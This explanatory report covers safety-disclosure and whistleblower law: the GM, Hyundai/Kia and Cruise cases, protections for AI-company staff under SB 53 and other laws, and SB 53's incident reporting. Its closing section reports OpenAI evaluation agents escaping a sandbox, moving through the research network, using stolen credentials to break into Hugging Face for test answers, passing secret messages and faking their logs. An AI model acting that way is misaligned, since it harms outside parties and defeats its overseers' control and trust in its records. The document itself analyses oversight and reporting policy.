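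The defect became public because of a lawsuit. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Cobalt lost power and crashed. An engineer working for her family's lawyer took apart the switch from her car and compared it with a new one. The parts inside were different, although the part numbers matched. GM began its recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to about 2.6 million cars. Its victim compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

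GM admitted in a 2015 agreement with prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the ignition switch defect to NHTSA, and it paid $900 million. Prosecutors said GM knew by about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. The law required GM to report the defect within five working days, but it took roughly 20 months. NHTSA's own fine in 2014 was $35 million, which was the most the law then allowed and equal to about two hours of GM's revenue, then above $150 billion a year.

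Fear also kept people quiet. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported that one manager had hesitated to press safety concerns about the Cobalt because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. GM had trained employees to avoid words such as "defect" in their documents. Federal law did not specifically protect car-industry whistleblowers until 2012, when Congress banned manufacturers, suppliers and dealers from retaliating against employees who report a defect. This law suits engineers better than AIR21 or Section 211 because an employee can report a defect without identifying a broken rule.

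### How NHTSA used the data

In June 2015 the Transportation Department's Inspector General examined how NHTSA had handled its early-warning data, with the ignition switch as the main example. The audit criticised the collection of the data, its analysis and the decisions about what to investigate:

- The reporting categories left manufacturers too much discretion. A stall caused by the switch might go under the engine, the electrical system or the airbags, which would split one pattern into several weaker ones.
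- NHTSA did little to verify that manufacturers' reports were complete and accurate.
- Its analysts did not follow standard statistical practice, so they could not reliably tell an unusual number of complaints from chance variation.
- One employee did the first sorting of all consumer complaints, around 330 a day, and set aside about nine in ten. Spending the entire working day on this would have allowed less than 90 seconds for each.
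- Staff had overlooked documents about the switch that they already held, including the trooper's report.

NHTSA accepted all 17 recommendations from the Inspector General's audit. The audit makes it hard to blame the failure only on GM's silence. GM did not report truthfully, but NHTSA also failed to read what it had received. Better statistics might not have been enough, because the most useful evidence was a single crash report that somebody had to read closely.

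### The Hyundai and Kia award

Congress added awards for car-industry whistleblowers in December 2015. The awards use the same percentages and threshold as the SEC's, but if a company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, a whistleblower must normally use it before going to NHTSA, unless they reasonably expect retaliation anyway.

Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had worked at Hyundai for more than 25 years, brought internal documents to NHTSA in August 2016. He told the agency that Hyundai was not doing enough about engines that could seize or catch fire. The company fired him that November and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled NHTSA's allegations that they had recalled 1.6 million vehicles too late and given the agency inaccurate information about the recalls.

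The settlements had a headline value of $210 million, but the companies paid only $81 million in cash. Much of the rest was money they had to spend on safety measures or would owe only if they broke the agreements. In November 2021, after Kim had waited five years, NHTSA awarded him more than $24 million, the maximum 30 percent of that cash. Congress had wanted the programme's detailed rules by mid-2017, but NHTSA did not finish them until December 2024, three years after the award.

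Kim's award came from a penalty for late and inaccurate disclosure. Without a duty to report defects promptly, NHTSA would have had less to punish and Kim might have received nothing. Hyundai had already recalled some of the cars in 2015, so his information was most valuable for showing that the recall was too narrow. The companies recalled many more cars in 2017. His information helped at an earlier stage than most tips rewarded in finance, but engines had already been failing on the road for years.

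### Crashes involving automated driving

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes faster when they involve self-driving cars or cars with advanced driver assistance, which steer and control their speed while a human driver supervises. The order covers crashes on public roads if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report a crash if its software switched off just before the collision. NHTSA relaxed several of the requirements starting in June 2025.

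| | 2021 order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, a hospital-treated injury, an inflated airbag, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day of learning of it, with an update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
| Crash whose only serious result is that a vehicle needs towing | Same as above | Five days for self-driving cars; no report for driver assistance |
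| Minor crash of a self-driving car | Monthly report | Monthly report if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000 |

The longer deadline gives companies time to get the facts right, but it also means the regulator learns of dangerous faults later. The higher threshold keeps scratched bumpers out of the data, along with some crashes that did little damage but revealed bad driving. Near-miss reporting is meant to catch small failures like these.

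NHTSA publishes the reports, which are easy to misuse. In the first release, which covered about ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. But Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than most of its competitors, and its cars could send crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer whose cars could not do this might learn of a crash only if the driver complained. The files do not include the number of miles driven, so they cannot show which system has the highest crash rate. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of a crash as confidential, which leaves outsiders with little information about what happened.

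### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The driverless car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

Cruise met its one-day deadline but did not say in its first report to NHTSA or in the ten-day update that the car had dragged her. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff played a video of the crash without explaining what it showed, and connection problems interrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

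A law firm that Cruise hired found that about a hundred employees had known about the dragging before the company met with regulators the next day. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators, and concluded that executives were preoccupied with correcting press reports that the Cruise car had caused the initial collision. It also concluded that staff had not set out to deceive officials, a finding that deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the review. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

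| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, a corrective plan and closer reporting |
| Justice Department | $500,000 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, while GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations across the country, recalled 950 cars to change their software, and lost its chief executive. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition.

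None of the hundred employees is known to have gone to a regulator before the story came out. An employee could have used the whistleblower protection for car-industry staff, which covers telling regulators that an employer has broken its duty to report. The largest possible award from NHTSA's penalty would have been $450,000, which might not have seemed much to an engineer with valuable shares in Cruise. Some employees may also have assumed that officials already knew, since the company had shown them the video.

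### The cases compared

| Case | Who knew | What the company had to report | Who revealed it | Had harm occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone | Company staff; some NRC staff knew of the practice | Departures from the safety analysis, with dates | An engineer, by petition | No |
| Davis-Besse | Some staff knew that deposits had blocked inspections; nobody is known to have seen the hole | Full and accurate answers about past inspections | Workers carrying out repairs | No, but the lining was close to failing |
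| GM ignition switch | Engineers, lawyers and some managers, each with part of the picture | The defect within five working days; claims every quarter | An engineer working for a victim's family | Yes, many deaths |
| Hyundai and Kia engines | Company engineers and managers | The defect within five working days, and accurate recall reports | An engineer, to NHTSA | Yes, engine failures and fires |
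| Cruise | About a hundred employees | A description of the crash within one day, and an update | Officials, after seeing or hearing of the full video | Yes, one serious injury |

The problems at Millstone and Davis-Besse were discovered before anyone was hurt, partly because nuclear regulation is detailed. Galatis could cite a 250-hour figure in a document that bound the company. The GM engineer's switch failed only an internal specification, so until cars crashed, a colleague had no comparable public rule to cite.

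However, the table can't be used to estimate how often the two tools work, because famous failures are not a random sample. None of the five hazards was revealed by a timely report from the company itself. This is to be expected in a list of scandals, since a company that promptly reports and repairs a fault rarely makes the news. The list also omits hazards that are still hidden.

After Millstone, the NRC reviewed how every American reactor moved its fuel, which provides something closer to a fair sample. Nine sites with 15 reactors had to change either their practices or their licensing documents. The country had about 110 reactors at the time, so the problem affected roughly one in seven. Most operators had kept to their rules, but the fault Galatis found extended well beyond one badly run company, and routine reports from the other eight sites had not alerted the NRC to it.

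## What can an employee of an AI company safely report?

At Millstone, George Galatis could compare what workers did with a limit that was binding on the company. People who test AI models seldom have such a limit to cite, because few rules limit how good a model may be at hacking or how much it may help someone make a dangerous virus. An alarming test result therefore may not show that the company has broken any law.

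Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect only reports of a legal violation. California's general whistleblower law has the same limit, though Bullock and Arnold call it the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies. They compare AI with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts did not settle whether such services were legal until 2005, so an employee who wanted to be certain of a violation before reporting it would have waited six years.

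Congress has protected federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger, railway workers who report hazardous conditions, and car workers who report defects, but no comparable federal law covers AI workers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Those who signed could not criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, and the ban had no end date.

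*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. Under pressure from the press, OpenAI soon apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but the law would have given Kokotajlo little help.

A few weeks later he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

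In July 2024 a complaint to the SEC alleged that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop anyone from talking to a regulator. Both accounts could be partly right, since a broadly worded contract can scare employees out of reporting even if the company never meant it to. In March 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses this problem only for communication with the SEC.

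In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern, though they accept that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation. A short gap between a complaint and a dismissal is useful evidence, as it was for Trevor Murray at UBS, but it can't establish which account is true.

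### The companies' own policies

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Transformer criticises the policy for offering few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal department, which would also defend the company if the employee sued. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing figures on how many people used its channels or the outcomes of their reports.

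The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), which compared eight companies, found that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025. Anthropic has since published one. AIWI, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, notes that this policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Other misconduct is covered by policies that Anthropic had not published. The reporting channel accepts anonymous reports and seems to be open to outside organisations that test Anthropic's models. This access is wider than under most laws, but Anthropic can change what counts as a breach by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy.

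Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. He declined to name the company. Meta and Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about their policies.

An internal policy is useful if managers want to hear about problems, but it protects employees much less if they don't, because most OpenAI staff work under contracts that let the company dismiss them without giving a reason.

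### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains the first state whistleblower rules written for AI. They apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law together create two levels of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of law, which now includes a breach of SB 53's disclosure rules. Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The act defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

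Even a covered employee cannot report just any danger. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and that danger must result from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of these things:

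- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

An employee may report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. This list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the companies' own incident reports. Someone warning of a catastrophic risk would therefore be safer going to the attorney general, who also runs a hotline.

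Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation, and every quarter it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that the standard for using the channel is lower than the standard for protection. An employee needs only good faith to use it, but if the company works out who she is and punishes her, she has a claim only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

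In court, as in *Murray v. UBS*, the employee must prove only that her report contributed to the company's action against her, while the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

A temporary injunction better addresses delays like the thirteen years Murray's case took. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues if the employee shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten the employee's colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

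SB 53 also bars frontier developers from signing contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. This ban addresses OpenAI's exit agreements more directly than a rule that only helps employees who are sued after speaking out.

The fine for retaliation is a weak deterrent. LawAI notes that California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for violating SB 53's disclosure rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Damages, legal costs and bad publicity are probably stronger deterrents.

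### Does SB 53 protect too few people?

Critics of California's AI law focus on its definition of a covered employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition unprecedented. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly.

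Nobody yet knows how broad this category of employees is. LawAI suggests that it might include everyone who works on information security, because one type of critical safety incident is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes loss of property. Or it might include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then some employees won't know whether they are included.

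Neither the act nor California's general law covers contractors, although AI companies hire them for safety testing. Both laws also exclude employees of the independent organisations that evaluate models before release. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would learn this only after losing her job.

The harm threshold also excludes many dangers, including, on LawAI's reading, one that would kill 49 people. The harm must come from a single incident, so if a widely used chatbot encouraged delusions that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate homes over a year, those deaths would probably not qualify. The OpenAI executive's concerns about child safety would face a similar problem unless she could connect them to a violation of law.

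There is a reasonable case for a narrow rule. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. A few good reports may help an attorney general's office more than many poor ones, as the SEC's experience with tips suggests. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee hand a company's technical secrets to competitors.

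The trade-secret argument is a better reason to limit who can receive a report, as SB 53 already does, than to limit who can make one. A secret sent to the attorney general is equally safe whether the sender is a safety researcher or another employee. The argument about expertise is stronger, but people outside the safety team often see important evidence. Ed Pierson, who warned Boeing about exhausted workers, managed production at the 737 factory. At an AI company, a software engineer might notice that someone has switched off a monitoring system.

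A fully protected report may also achieve nothing, because the official who receives it may have no power to stop the release. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. It is too early to say how many people have used the law, because the attorney general's required annual reports of anonymised information about these warnings start on 1 January 2027.

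### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House has a companion bill, H.R.3460.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of their job or the size of the model. They could report an "AI security vulnerability", which is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or near the state of the art. They could also report an "AI violation", which is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

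Protection would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. The employee would need only a reasonable belief, as under SB 53. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, complaints would start at the Labor Department and could go on to a jury trial, and waivers and forced arbitration would be banned.

The bill generally gives an employee six years from the retaliation to sue, but she must complain to the Labor Department first. She may have only 90 days to do that, because the bill sets no separate deadline for the complaint and adopts the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law, which have that limit.

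Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about a failure to respond. They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that an employer could point to almost any response, however cosmetic. Her burden might be lighter than they fear, since a reasonable belief on both points should be enough. But her first report may still be unprotected, because when she first tells her manager about a danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

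Under the bill, an employee who wins would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Another gap is that the bill does not say whether back pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If an engineer on $560,000, half of it in shares, won after two years without work, double back pay before interest would be $1.12 million if only her salary counted and $2.24 million if the shares did too. Kokotajlo risked equity that he had already earned, and courts may treat that differently from shares that would have vested later.

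Gitau and colleagues suggest several other changes:

- Add violations of state AI laws, since the bill covers only federal ones. As written, it would not protect a report that a company had breached SB 53.
- Forbid contracts that discourage reports, as the SEC's rule does, instead of only making them unenforceable.
- Protect the immigration status of foreign staff, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.
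- Presume retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report, as California law already does.
- Let courts issue injunctions, and fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be as much as $200 million per violation.

They also want protection for going public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. This would be new in American law, as they acknowledge, though the EU's directive has similar conditions. Bullock and Arnold consider the bill's present limit sensible because of trade secrets. The bill also offers no award, so it would make speaking up less risky but provide no financial incentive to do it.

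### What happens when Congress ends

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that needs no recorded vote, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A single senator can block a bill under this procedure by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes how objections stopped several unrelated bills at around the same time. The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November.

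The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its sponsors can introduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again.

Another route was the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to it. Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill in November, when chip exports dominated the discussion, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The protections would become law this way only if the final text included them.

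Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. That need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader bills that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator could act on a warning in ways California's attorney general cannot. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's whistleblower rules should remain in force where they are stronger.

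### Europe and New York

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and that protection has applied since 2 August 2026. The directive includes a presumption of retaliation and protects a wide range of people, including relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. SB 53 doesn't cover relatives, which LawAI thinks is a real deterrent to reporting around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

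The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched a secure online tool for reports in November 2025. For more than eight months after that, people could report a breach of the AI Act, but Article 87 did not yet protect them, and they had to rely mainly on the tool to keep their identity secret.

The directive still covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act makes a breach easier to identify. It requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, so a company that finds a grave danger and ignores it may well be breaking the law. Location is a bigger obstacle for many employees. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but if her American employer then fires her, a European court may have no authority over the dismissal.

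New York protects reports of danger more generously than California does. Under its general whistleblower law, both employees and contractors can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without identifying a violation. LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person. They are normally expected to try to tell the employer before going to a public agency, but there are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger.

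### A tester finds a dangerous capability

Bullock and Arnold imagine a routine safety test that shows a new model can be prompted, with some effort, to plan and carry out damaging cyberattacks. The company is under pressure to release the model and adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around.

Suppose the tester works on the safety team of a large frontier developer in San Francisco, and she expects an attack to cost its victims $60 million. She is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. But the damage is below $1 billion and a human would direct the attack, so the danger does not meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. California's general law does not protect her either, because the company has broken no rule. If she tells her manager about the danger and he fires her for it, she may have no claim.

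Suppose a test shows that a model gives expert-level help in making a virus that could kill thousands of people. SB 53 protects an employee whose job includes assessing that danger if she reasonably believes it exists and tells her manager or the attorney general. An engineer who maintains the test servers and reads the same results may have no such protection, because assessing the danger is not part of his job.

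| Law | Does it cover the cyberattack finding? | Does it cover the virus finding? | Who can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Only if the company breaks a law | Only if the company breaks a law | Employees | A government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | The attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with authority to act |
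| New York's general law | Probably | Yes | Employees and contractors | A supervisor or a public body |
| EU directive and AI Act | If it reveals a breach of the act | If it reveals a breach of the act | Employees, contractors and their staff, among others | The company, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in limited cases |
| Federal bill (not law) | Once the company fails to respond appropriately | Once the company fails to respond appropriately | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act |

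The tester's position is worse if she works for an outside evaluation organisation. Her employer may not want to punish her, but the developer can cut off the organisation's access to its models, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would prevent that. *Lawson v. FMR*, in which the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's contractors, is a precedent for covering her. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

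The San Francisco tester in the cyberattack case is in a stronger position if her company broke its own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the framework promised an outside review before release and the company skipped it, she can report that as a violation of law, and so can the engineer who maintains the servers.

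## What must AI developers disclose, and did the law catch the incidents of 2026?

The safety framework that the San Francisco tester could cite is one of four disclosures that SB 53 requires. Developers must publish the first two and send the other two confidentially to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The table follows the text of the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

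| Disclosure | Who makes it | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | At all times, with a review every year |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
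| Incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES, or the police or another suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours for immediate danger |

### What the public can read

A framework explains how a company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside testers and the security of its model weights. The company decides what to say about each. A developer could set its threshold for hacking very high, or say that it seldom uses outside testers, and still have a lawful framework.

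The company must then keep its promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the penalty. A company can also drop a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

Each transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. Developers may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many already published with each new model. Anthropic supported the bill partly because, without a legal duty, competition could push companies to cut back their voluntary disclosures, as it argued in a letter that appears in California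 Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for state lawmakers.

A company may wait until it releases the model to publish the report, so customers will already be using the model by the time readers spot any serious gap. The company may also black out trade secrets and security details, though it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the approach as letting companies design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims. Those government checks are weak under SB 53. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

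### What only the state sees

AI companies use their newest models internally before selling them. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these models are usually more capable than anything on the market and may have fewer safeguards. A transparency report is due only when outsiders get to use a model, so the quarterly summary is the only routine report about a model that stays inside the company. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use, but lawmakers removed that requirement in September 2025.

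The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed even confidential quarterly reports, calling them unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from Cal OES.

The act requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk but doesn't say how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for assessing less, much as Matthews and Postlewaite's sellers avoided tests whose results they would have to publish. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and then to do what it described.

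An incident report can be very short. Cal OES's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A nuclear operator's report, by contrast, gives other plants enough detail to check their own equipment. Other AI developers will not see SB 53 reports, since the act exempts the reports from California's public records law. Cal OES may pass incident reports to other agencies, lawmakers and the federal government. From January 2027 it must also publish an anonymised annual summary, which may reveal little when only a handful of companies are covered.

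Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but the act's fines apply only to large ones.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Companies have to report only a "critical safety incident", and the act recognises four kinds.

| Kind of incident | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission | It "results in death or bodily injury" |
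| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm has resulted |
| The developer loses control of a model | It causes "death or bodily injury" |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The first three kinds need actual harm. For the second, the harm would presumably have to be on the scale of the catastrophic risks described earlier. A thief could copy all the weights of a leading model, and SB 53 would not require the company to tell the state unless somebody got hurt. (The whistleblower part of the act has a slightly broader definition, which also counts theft that causes loss of property.)

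So SB 53 leaves out most near misses, such as when a model escapes its developer's control and an engineer shuts it down before anyone is injured. This resembles the stuck valve at the solvent plant, where an operator vented by hand. A nuclear operator would often have to report such a safeguard failure.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, the September 2025 amendments narrowed the definition by limiting several kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

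A high threshold may keep a regulator from missing a serious report among many trivial ones. NHTSA, the car regulator, could barely read all the complaints it received. But those complaints came from millions of drivers, while SB 53 covers a few companies. Arnold and Llerena also reply that such a short report is very little burden, so the law can require more of them.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

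The definition had its first large test in July 2026. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation to measure how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes OpenAI's account of the escape. The sandbox had one link to the outside, an internal service that fetched software from public libraries. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, then worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred it might store the answers to their test. The agents used stolen credentials, among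 other methods, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

Several of the later dates come from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity, as it later acknowledges |
| June to July | Agents exploit the flaw and reach the internet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has already detected and stopped the intrusion, announces it |
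| 21 July | OpenAI says that its own models were responsible |
| 10 August | A state official testifies that the event was not reportable |
| By 24 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| Late August | Two outside research groups publish their investigation |
| By 9 September | California's attorney general has announced an investigation |

The victim therefore found the attack before the company that caused it had linked the attack to its own test. OpenAI said it had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, so officials had some information, but apparently not through SB 53's reporting system.

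At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

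### Was the state's reading right?

Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were uncertain about each part of that definition.

The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. That might count as deceiving the developer, or the agents might simply have used every means available to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local reported that a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. These findings make deception much easier to argue, and they came out after the state official had testified.

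The act's exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack within a closed environment. KQED reports that the act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the text is narrower. Arnold and Llerena think a company would have trouble fitting an unplanned attack on a real business into the exception.

They see the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" as the hardest to meet, because a break-in with no injuries and modest costs falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An advocate for reporting could answer that the agents attacked a computer system without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the act lists as routes to catastrophe. A court could reasonably go either way. The state's reading is defensible, but the faked logs make it look less certain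 than the testimony suggested.

This uncertainty is a fault in the law whichever reading is correct. To know whether an incident is reportable, a company must decide whether a model was deceptive and how much the risk of catastrophe has grown. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are supposed to supply the facts for such judgments, so the law should not require companies to make them before reporting.

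### What a compulsory report would have added

Even if the hack had been reportable, a 15-day deadline counted from 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role, would not have led to earlier disclosure, because it would have run until 5 August. The deadline would have fallen before the announcement if OpenAI's knowledge goes back to the irregular activity in May, but nobody outside the company has established exactly what it knew then.

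The report might also have been less informative than OpenAI's public statement. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a short summary would not answer, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. The act requires Cal OES to review incident reports but gives it no power to demand more detail.

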